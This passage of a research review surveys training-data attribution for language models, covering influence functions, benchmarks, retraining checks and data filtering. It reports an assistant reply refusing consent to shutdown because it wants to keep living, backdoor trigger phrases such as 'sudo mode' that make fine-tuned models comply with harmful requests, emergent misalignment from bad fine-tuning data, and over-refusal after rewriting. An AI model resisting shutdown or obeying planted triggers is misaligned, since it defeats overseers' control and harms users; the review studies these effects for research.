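The training data is often harder to get. Llama 3's developers did not publish its training corpus, so Choe and colleagues searched a public collection of web text that they assumed the model had mostly seen. As with TracIn, a high score for one of these texts is not evidence that the model trained on it.

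TracIn and SOURCE need checkpoints saved during training. The Llama and Qwen developers released only final checkpoints, so outsiders can apply these methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves. LESS avoids this by running its own short training stage, which also supplies Adam's averages. The full form of TRAK requires training several more models. MAGIC needs the most, because it must repeat the training run exactly, with the same code, data order and random choices.

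Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to full replay that the budget allows. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, following the design of an earlier MAGIC experiment, and measured the LDS with 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it needs from training | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | a repeatable run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | a few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | the final model | 0.26 |
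| TrackStar | the final model and optimizer averages | 0.18 |

TrackStar came last partly because it was the only one of the four to compress its gradients, to 1,024 numbers for each weight matrix. That compression also makes it possible to index hundreds of millions of passages. MAGIC's result comes from a short fine-tuning run, and the failures on longer runs that started from random parameters suggest that more access and computation would not be enough to reproduce it for pretraining.

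## What influence scores suggest about how language models generalise

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. No one had previously applied them to a language model as large as even the smallest of these. They used EK-FAC to score at least 10 million sequences of pretraining text against queries that included simple facts, code, translation and conversations with an AI assistant.

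Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretrained models, whereas the assistant had also been fine-tuned. The scores therefore help explain why a pretrained model might produce such a reply, but not why the assistant produced that reply rather than another. They never retrained a model without the texts they identified as influential, so the scores are the only evidence for their findings.

### Many texts, each with a small effect

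In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of training sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The real concentration may be higher, because small random scores inflate the total when only positive scores are counted.

Yet even the top sequences had small effects. A score of 1 nat means adding one copy of a text would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. For comparison, a completion with a probability of one in a million contains about 14 nats of information. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a sequence above 1. One sequence reached 2.57 for another query on the smallest model. They conclude that the model learned these completions from many texts together.

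Low influence scores don't rule out memorisation. For famous quotations, the 100 highest-scoring training sequences all contained nearly identical passages, but the top score for Tolstoy's line about happy families was only 0.009. The model probably knew the line so well that another copy would have made little difference. Someone has to read the training texts to tell memorisation from broader learning. Grosse and colleagues did this for many of the assistant's ordinary replies and found no copied sentences or paragraphs, even among texts selected for sharing words with the reply.

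### More abstract matches in larger models

In the smallest model, influential texts often shared only a few words with the query. In the largest, they tended to share its subject or method:

| Query | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A sum about selling clips | A legal dispute over clips in a lift accident | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
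| Why an assistant should not trade safety for helpfulness | A passage containing "race to the bottom" | A discussion of how to design an AI agent's goals |
| Search code with uninformative variable names | The letters A, B and C, repeated | The same search algorithm in Java |
| A superintelligent agent's plan to make paperclips | The word "paper", repeated | An article about the dangers of self-aware machines |

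These are selected examples. Three of the four texts in the last column ranked second, third or fourth. Grosse and colleagues had also set aside texts whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, although they did not know whether those scores were errors. For simple facts, the top texts often contained the answer, even for the smallest model.

In larger models, training texts also had more influence on queries in other languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for two queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size.

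On average, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly across the layers. But for quotations and simple facts it was concentrated in the upper layers, and for mathematics, code and translation in the middle ones. When Grosse and colleagues used only the upper layers for the query about inflation, the highest-scoring text was about the Consumer Price Index, whereas with only the middle layers it was a list of other economic indicators. Scores from the last layer alone could therefore miss texts that are related in meaning but not in wording.

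### The order of words

The highest-scoring training texts for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To find out whether the order mattered, Grosse and colleagues wrote texts about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of Astrobia, and scored them without training the model on them.

Rewording a text changed its influence score little as long as the name came after the office. Putting the name first lowered the score sharply, and then deleting the office lowered it no further, so the remaining influence came from the name itself rather than its connection to the office. The same pattern appeared in translation. For an English-to-Mandarin query, a text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116. Putting the Mandarin first in each pair lowered the score to 0.030, close to the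 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent the preceding words and its upper layers predict the next ones. If so, learning to predict a person's name from the office they held would change different parameters from learning to predict the office from the name. But a full training run might connect the two directions in a way that these local scores can't detect.

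### A model that objects to being shut down

In one query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and wants to continue.

For the smallest model, the most influential texts included a history of Anglican bishops in America and an article about Israeli coalition politics, which shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the largest model, the most influential text came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew can't stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Many of the other influential texts were science fiction about machines with humanlike feelings, often including a desire to survive.

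Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating such stories at an abstract level. They regard the results as weak evidence that the reply didn't come from planning, because if it had, they would have expected to see influential texts about complex plans. But they acknowledge that a model could learn to plan from so many texts that none would stand out.

The evidence against planning is also weak because a reply about wanting to survive resembles survival stories whether or not the model was planning, so those stories could score highly in either case. The scores do suggest that stories like these made the reply more likely in a pretrained model. They don't show whether the assistant had a lasting goal of staying on, whether it would have acted to prevent a shutdown, or whether it would have consented to being shut down if the stories had been missing from its training data. Answering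 the last question would require removing the stories and repeating both pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Reasoning and factual questions

A model could answer a mathematics question by recalling the answer or by applying a method it has learned. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of each in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored the influence of 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) on the models' responses to 40 reasoning and 40 factual questions per model. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations, and the scores covered the model's working as well as its answer.

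For each pair of questions, researchers correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents on one question with their scores on the other. Questions of the same mathematical type usually had positively correlated scores, and the correlation was strongest for slope questions in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation. A document that helps with one slope question therefore tends to help with others, even though the numbers differ, while different facts mostly depend on different documents. Similar wording doesn't seem to explain this, because control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation. However, some of the correlation came from how the models laid out their steps.

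Ruis and colleagues also looked for answers and methods among the top documents:

| | 7 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The methods included formulas and a JavaScript function that finds the line through two points. This supports the idea that the models learned a procedure. But the missing answers are evidence for this only if the sample contained them. A further search found lower-ranked documents with the answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For slopes and equations, it found answers to only three steps in total, so those answers may have been absent from the sample.

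Code also influenced answers to reasoning questions. StackExchange, a programming and question-and-answer site, supplied about ten times as many of the top documents for these questions as its share of the training data would predict, and other code sources supplied about twice as many. These sources were similarly over-represented among the most harmful documents, so the scores don't show whether adding more code would help overall.

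Individual documents usually had less influence on answers that required reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the information in the answer. This could mean that the models draw on many common documents when they reason, or that they rely on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider the second explanation unlikely because the questions were simple and the top documents were clearly relevant.

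The researchers tested their method by removing data only in fine-tuning, so their findings about pretraining rest on influence scores alone. On a reading-comprehension task with 8,000 training examples, accuracy fell to 38% when they removed the 2,000 highest-scoring examples, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 at random.

### Learning grammar from indirect evidence

Language models can learn a grammatical rule even when researchers remove the sentences that directly demonstrate it. To find out what the models learn it from, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, 2026) trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. The models were small enough for the researchers to check the results by retraining from scratch.

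The study covered 15 grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow a rule. The loss for each pair is the logistic loss that TRAK also uses, applied to the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. For each phenomenon, the study scored every training sentence by its influence on this loss, filtered out direct examples of the rule, and kept the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the data.

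They then removed those sentences and retrained each model with the same starting parameters and data order. For all 15 phenomena and all five models, accuracy on new pairs fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

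Removing the sentences selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those selected for another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3. This makes it unlikely that the selected sentences were just generally useful.

The influential sentences often shared grammatical structure with the rule being tested. One pair tests whether a model prefers "her" to "herself" in "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her". An influential sentence for this pair was "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him", which also has a clause beginning with "that" but doesn't fully match the filter. In the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could compare structure, the influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. Related phenomena also shared more influential sentences, with an average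 overlap of 11.7%, compared with 5.8% for unrelated ones.

This is much stronger evidence than a list of plausible texts, but it concerns large groups of sentences, not the score of any one sentence. The damage also tended to be greatest for rules the models had barely learned, where removal may have changed a preference for certain sentence patterns more than any knowledge of grammar. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples had slipped through the filters.

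### Tracing a part of the model to its data

The query can also be the behaviour of one part of the model instead of an output. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* replaces the query's loss with a measure of how well that part performs its function, and uses only that part's parameters. The main experiments concern induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely.

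The researchers scored the texts on which four Pythia models (14 million to 160 million parameters) were trained while these heads were forming. They then repeated that stretch of training with changed data. Removing high-scoring texts, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and duplicating those texts made them form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same amount of randomly chosen text had little effect.

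The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and even meaningless strings. These texts affected when the attention heads formed more than whether they formed. The heads eventually reached similar strength whichever texts the researchers removed or duplicated, and they still began to develop when 95% of the texts in that stretch contributed nothing to training.

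Grosse and colleagues had expected influence functions to miss the formation of induction heads, because it requires several parameter matrices to change together. These experiments suggest that scores computed while the heads are forming can still identify data that speeds up their formation. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text also rose and fell with the heads. This is consistent with the heads causing that ability, though repetitive text could have improved it in other ways. The researchers also scored data for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them.

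Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scores for a single output tend to favour texts with similar wording. They instead target a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as being "evil". To test this, they fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters on an equal mix of harmless and flawed data. The flawed data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait. On the 7-billion-parameter model, targeting the direction worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A much simpler method, which measures how strongly each example activates the direction, was about 20 times faster and did comparably well in many settings.

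Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, fitted a linear model that predicts from 75 internal features whether a 3-billion-parameter Llama model will refuse a request. They estimated how a training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the linear model's weights. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points compared with training on all 200. But the linear model's weights are a poor guide to why the Llama model refuses, because on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests its predictions were right only 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

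## Do high-scoring examples cause the behaviour?

Most claims about what large language models learned from particular texts are based on influence scores that nobody has checked by retraining. Retraining a large pretrained model costs too much, so researchers use cheaper checks. They test whether high-scoring texts state the fact that a model produced, whether the scores can find data known to have taught a small model something, and whether changing the high-scoring examples in a fine-tuning set changes the model.

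### Finding the text that states a fact

Fact tracing means finding the training examples from which a model learned a particular fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for this task in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, and Park and colleagues later used the benchmark to test TRAK. Gradient methods and methods that compare a model's internal representations were both less precise than BM25, which doesn't use the model. One obstacle was gradient saturation, meaning that once a model has learned a fact well, the examples it learned from produce only small gradients.

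The same gap appeared at a much larger scale. Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar, their method for searching a whole pretraining corpus, on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is. In one test, it searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, of which only two or three stated a typical fact. Earlier tests had used only about 300 wrong texts. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 against 300 wrong texts but 0.001 against the full set.

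They also measured whether the retrieved texts affect the model, using what they call a tail-patch test. For each retrieved text, they trained the finished model for one more step on that text alone, with the pretraining settings, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They then averaged this increase over the top ten texts for each fact.

| Texts chosen by | Wikipedia: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: rise in probability | C4: reciprocal rank | C4: rise in probability |
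|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.300 | 0.71% | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| Labels (sentences that state the fact) | 1 | 0.52% | | |

BM25 and the embeddings were better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but the text TrackStar chose had more effect on the model. It raised the fact's probability more than even the sentences labelled as stating the fact did. Park and colleagues had seen a similar effect in fine-tuning, where removing the abstracts TRAK ranked highest hurt the model's performance more than removing every abstract labelled with the facts.

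The tail-patch test favours gradient methods, because a gradient dot product predicts the effect of one training step. The test also measures what a text would add at the end of training, which may differ from what it contributed earlier. The model had already trained on C4 twice, so training again on a passage that originally taught it a fact might have little further effect. Since C4 was the model's only training data, the Wikipedia test identifies sentences that could teach the model a fact, rather than the sentences it learned the fact from.

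Scaling every gradient to the same length raised the tail-patch result on the Wikipedia sentences from 0.35% to 0.65%. This is hard to explain as a built-in advantage, because the scaling discards the size of each text's effect and so ought to lower the result. Chang and colleagues take the increase to mean that the largest raw scores are mostly noise.

### What the other texts contribute

Many of the passages that TrackStar ranks highly without stating the fact are still related to it. For facts whose two names occur together between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, nearly 40% of the top ten passages supported the fact, and about another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. (Another language model judged whether each passage supported the fact. In a check by hand, it was wrong about 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected.)

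Some of these passages suggest how the model might have guessed. It correctly gave "Addis Ababa" to complete a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may know that the name is Ethiopian and little else about him. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. A passage can also help by making an answer more likely in general, and 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer.

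Other high-scoring passages look like errors. The top-ranked passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a comedy podcast. A page that repeated "this entry is only available in English" ranked third for the model's wrong answer that *Présent* is in English. A passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so a weak connection repeated many times can add up to a high score.

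A text that states a fact can have little influence if the model has already learned that fact. Other texts can have more influence without stating the fact, because they support a guess. Influential texts and texts that state the fact overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer, which suggests that better models rely more on text that states the facts.

### When the words no longer match

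Fact tracing suits BM25 because a sentence stating a fact usually contains the same names as the question. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for attribution methods on language models, removed this advantage by replacing names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft. The altered texts gave a consistent but false account. The tests then measured the share of supporting texts that each method placed in its top 50.

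| Method | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31% | 31% |
| Representation similarity | 38% | 63% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 49% | 63% |
| Gradient dot product | 47% | 23% |

Once the shared words were removed, gradients beat BM25, although on the larger model they had to be scaled to the same length first. So BM25's earlier lead came at least partly from the way the benchmarks were built. But on Llama, gradients did no better than representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and needs no gradients.

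### Removing a pattern and looking for it

A stricter test starts with data that is known to have taught the model something. Sindlinger and colleagues (November 2026) removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the remaining text. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences evidently enabled the first model to answer these queries correctly, so a good attribution method should find them.

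The models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Each query was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. The methods ranked a sample of 5 million training sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence minus their influence on the ungrammatical one. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the removed pattern.

| What they removed | Example of a correct and an incorrect sentence | Highest precision at 10 |
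|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Questions with "which" and similar words | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, from a general corpus | | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | | 26% |

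(The 51% is the highest figure across the two patterns in those rows.)

The study compared three ways of handling curvature. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity with no curvature correction was the weakest throughout. This agrees with earlier evidence that handling curvature better gives better scores, though the study used only one training run per corpus size.

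BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly. The two sentences in each pair differ only in a word like "himself", so subtracting one score from the other leaves a search for that word. BM25 matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else. Its result for facts is a little unfair, because the subtraction also removes the shared name. For example, comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves a search for "France". BM25 did much better on facts when it used only the correct sentence.

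That subtraction also limits how far the results apply to ordinary use, since someone investigating a model's output rarely has a matching wrong answer to subtract. Scoring the correct sentence alone gave similar rankings for "there" sentences, questions and facts, but was not enough for reflexives and negation.

Most of the other high-scoring sentences were relevant in some way. "The boy hurt his knee" can support "the boy hurt himself", because it also links a pronoun to the right noun. For negation, the top sentences often contained a negative or a word like "anymore", but not both. These sentences may well be real causes. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai and colleagues retrained small models without such indirect evidence, and grammatical accuracy fell more than when they removed random sentences. A precision of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the other 70% of the top sentences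 were irrelevant.

For facts learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten contained both names. Another 66% contained one of the two, such as Paris without France. About 22% were fragments with no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling gradients to the same length, which stops long passages from dominating TrackStar's results but gives a single name in a very short text as much weight as a whole paragraph.

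The facts were hard to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose two names occurred together in at least ten training sentences, and deleted all of those sentences. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the names if that name was rare. The share of these facts that the Wikipedia model answered correctly fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The model could evidently predict some answers from other text, and for those answers there is no small set of sentences that an attribution method could find.

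### Influence functions and a simpler search

In fine-tuning, the datasets are small enough for researchers to plant examples and see whether a method finds them. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient methods with representation similarity on two 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. The first task was to trace a harmful answer to harmful training examples, and the second was to match a question to training examples of the same type. In the third, the training data contained backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that make the model comply with harmful requests, and the method had to find examples with the same phrase.

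These figures measure how often the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was of the expected kind. DataInf is a fast approximation to the inverse Hessian for low-rank adapters.

| Task | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 95% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7% | 98% |
| Type of emotion | 27% | 27% | 33% | 89% |
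| Type of sentence change | 14% | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Type of arithmetic problem | 98% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Backdoor, one phrase | 72% | 72% | 73% | 100% |
| Backdoor, five phrases | 43% | 43% | 26% | 100% |

Li and colleagues propose three reasons for the poor results. They argue that when the Hessian has low rank, damping outweighs the curvature, so the damped inverse is almost the same in every direction. They find that scores are unstable as fine-tuning converges. They also argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.24 points after the harmless data and by 90.7 points after the harmful data.

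The third argument fails because an influence score depends on how the parameters' movement lines up with the query's gradient, not on how far they move. Two movements of equal length can therefore have opposite scores. The low-rank argument is also incomplete. A low-rank Hessian is flat in most directions, but the training gradients lie mainly in the curved ones. In a direction with a curvature of 10 and damping of 1, the correct multiplier is 1/11, and ignoring the curvature would make it 1.

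Still, LiSSA's results were almost identical to those of plain dot products, so the curvature correction evidently did very little in these experiments. The results are therefore stronger evidence against gradient dot products on fine-tuned adapters than against influence functions in general. The accuracy of 0.1% is also much worse than the 8% expected from random choice, which points to a systematic error. None of the gradient scores was scaled for length, so a few harmless examples with large gradients may have ranked first for almost every query.

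Results in *DATE-LM* support that explanation but show that scaling isn't a complete solution. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe replies to harmful requests, such as refusals. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. It compares methods applied to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters against WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text.

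| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Adding the safe replies hurt every attribution method. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same request have a lot in common, including the request, but training on them should push the model in opposite directions. Confusing the two is a more serious error than returning a passage about the wrong orchestra. Representation similarity, which did well in Li and colleagues' tests, has the same weakness.

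Neither paper's detection results show directly that the planted examples caused the behaviour, but both groups also retrained some models. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on examples chosen by representation similarity did better on the emotion and sentence tasks than those fine-tuned on examples chosen by influence. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe, and the retrained models behaved more safely.

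### Removing the data behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. It is a good test for attribution because developers can know exactly which examples were bad, even though the harmful outputs look nothing like them.

Kowal and colleagues found that removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained models less "evil". They also trained models on only the top 10–20% of examples, and these were often more evil than models trained on the full mixture. For insecure code, another language model gave the model trained on the full dataset an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected examples a score about ten times as high. The two results together are much better evidence that high-scoring examples cause the behaviour than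 the removal result alone, because removing any large part of a half-bad dataset takes away some of the bad data.

Their examples also suggest why tracing an internal direction worked better than tracing the loss on an output. For a query about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions gave high scores to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. With the "evil" direction as the target, the top examples were about conspiracy theories and crime. Some of the errors that people attribute to the method therefore come from the choice of query.

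Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), got a much weaker result from EK-FAC on a similar problem. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed half of the mixture in different ways, and retrained.

| Method for choosing what to remove | Share of removed examples that were bad | Misaligned answers after retraining |
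|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a linear classifier on activations) | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC's advantage over random removal is within the noise, since each rate comes from 800 answers. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method did, yet left twice as much misalignment. If that isn't due to a chance difference between training runs, EK-FAC picked the bad examples that contributed least to the misalignment. In this case, simply reading the data was enough to find and remove the examples that caused it.

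### Behaviours that survive filtering

The rest of Rosser and Lee's experiments concerned ordinary habits of an AI assistant. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

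Filtering had a clear effect on only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. For the other behaviours, no method did much better than removing examples at random, not even the probe and the language-model judge that had worked so well on emergent misalignment. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model say it less.

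Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, also produced most of these behaviours. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned to act as an assistant before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings this out, along with all the habits that go with it. Refusal was again an exception and did not increase after training on narrow data. Filtering worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of the model that had seen less assistant-like text, as one would expect if this explanation is right.

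Rosser and Lee also removed every bold marker from the training data, and the model used bold just as often. That result is less certain, because a commenter on their post tried a quick replication in which removing bold from the right examples did help, and could not reproduce the original difference between the models before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also used only 1% of the full dataset, so the results may not apply to the complete procedure.

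### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Removing an example only takes away what the model learned from it. Developers can also keep the example's question and change its answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same examples.

They studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters against 300 such questions. They then took the 2.5% of examples with the highest scores, or the 2.5% with the lowest, and deleted them, counted them twice, or replaced their answers. Every run used the same data order.

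If the scores predicted the effects of training, deleting the most helpful examples should make the model abstain less, and counting them twice should make it abstain more. Neither happened reliably. The effects were unstable during training, barely differed from those of random examples, and were sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either.

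Models abstained much more when the rewritten answers declined the question and much less when they attempted it. Both changes were larger than those from rewriting random examples. Rewriting the lowest-scoring examples also worked well. Some of them gave a confident answer to a question that deserved an abstention, which trained the model against the desired behaviour. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with the new answers, these examples changed from harmful to helpful.

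A further experiment applied the same procedure to refusing unsafe requests. Before any change, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.79 on WildJailbreak and 0.84 on HarmBench, two sets of harmful prompts where a higher score is safer.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | WildJailbreak: highest-scoring | WildJailbreak: random | HarmBench: highest-scoring | HarmBench: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
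| Rewrite to refuse | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Count twice | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Delete | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Rewriting examples clearly matters more than reweighting them, but the benefit of choosing them by influence varies. On WildJailbreak, random examples worked as well as those chosen by influence for teaching the model to comply. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals also taught the model to refuse too much, lowering its score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.52 to 0.25.

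The success of rewriting shows that EK-FAC can find questions where the answer matters for a particular behaviour. It doesn't confirm the influence scores, because a new answer has a new gradient, which the original score doesn't measure. Luo and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that EK-FAC just finds questions on the right subject, by instead selecting the examples that most strongly activated an internal direction for unanswerable questions. These worked about as well for reducing abstention but much less well for increasing it, probably because many of them already had answers that declined the question.

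### Do the methods agree with one another?

If several methods measured the same thing with different amounts of error, their rankings should broadly agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families. The families are based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random examples each time.

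Methods from different families agreed little, and this held across models. Rank correlations between gradient and embedding methods were negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tried to predict which of two examples one method would rank higher, using only the difference between another method's scores for them. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. The only pairs from different families to exceed 65% consisted of a word-matching method and a text-embedding method.

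Influence functions and gradient similarity, both gradient-based methods, had almost no rank correlation on average, but scores from either method could predict well which of two examples the other ranked higher. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as the methods agreeing on individual comparisons but not on the whole ranking. However, the predictor was fitted separately for each query and could reverse the order if that worked better, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall's τ of either 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the two methods agree on some queries and give nearly opposite rankings on others, which is a serious disagreement for anyone who needs to know whether an example helped or harmed.

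Methods that disagree can still be equally useful for some purposes. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao and colleagues used several methods to choose pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model. After brief training from an early checkpoint, the average score on seven tests was 46.7 with random data and between 47.5 and 47.8 with every other method. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as random selection, while a classifier that picks educational text took 1.07 times as much and scored slightly higher. Many different selections can improve a model by about the same amount, so success at choosing data is weak evidence that a method has identified the examples responsible for an output.

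### Why the results are often weak

Poor approximation is part of the explanation. Scaling the gradients and correcting for curvature both improved the results in several tests, which wouldn't happen if the scores were accurate. The strongest evidence is the fine-tuning test, where MAGIC predicted the effects of removing random data almost perfectly, while EK-FAC did no better than chance. Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice is probably another case of poor approximation, because the bad examples were enough to explain the behaviour and other methods found them.

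Sometimes the score and the test measure different things. The loss on a harmful answer depends on its subject, wording and length as well as its harmfulness, so the examples that most affect the loss may have little to do with harm. Subtracting the score for a matching wrong answer, or tracing an internal direction, narrows the query and has given better results. Fact-tracing benchmarks assume that the text stating a fact is the one that taught it, so they penalise methods that find other causes. Influence functions also estimate how a trained model responds to a small change, not what retraining from scratch would produce.

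Neither explanation accounts for the assistant habits that survived every kind of filtering. The language-model judge uses no gradients and doesn't approximate retraining, but it also failed. The most likely reason is that no small part of the data was responsible. If any 1,000 of the 25,000 examples are enough to bring out a habit, deleting the 6,250 most influential ones won't remove it, however accurately a method ranks them. Kowal and colleagues found such redundancy in a real set of conversations, where a model trained on 5% of the data followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it.

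These explanations lead to different predictions. If poor approximation is the main problem, removing the examples that MAGIC ranks highest should weaken the assistant habits more than removing random ones. If the influence is redundant, removing even those examples should make little difference, and only removing most of the data, or changing what the model learns from it, would weaken the habits. Nobody appears to have run that comparison.
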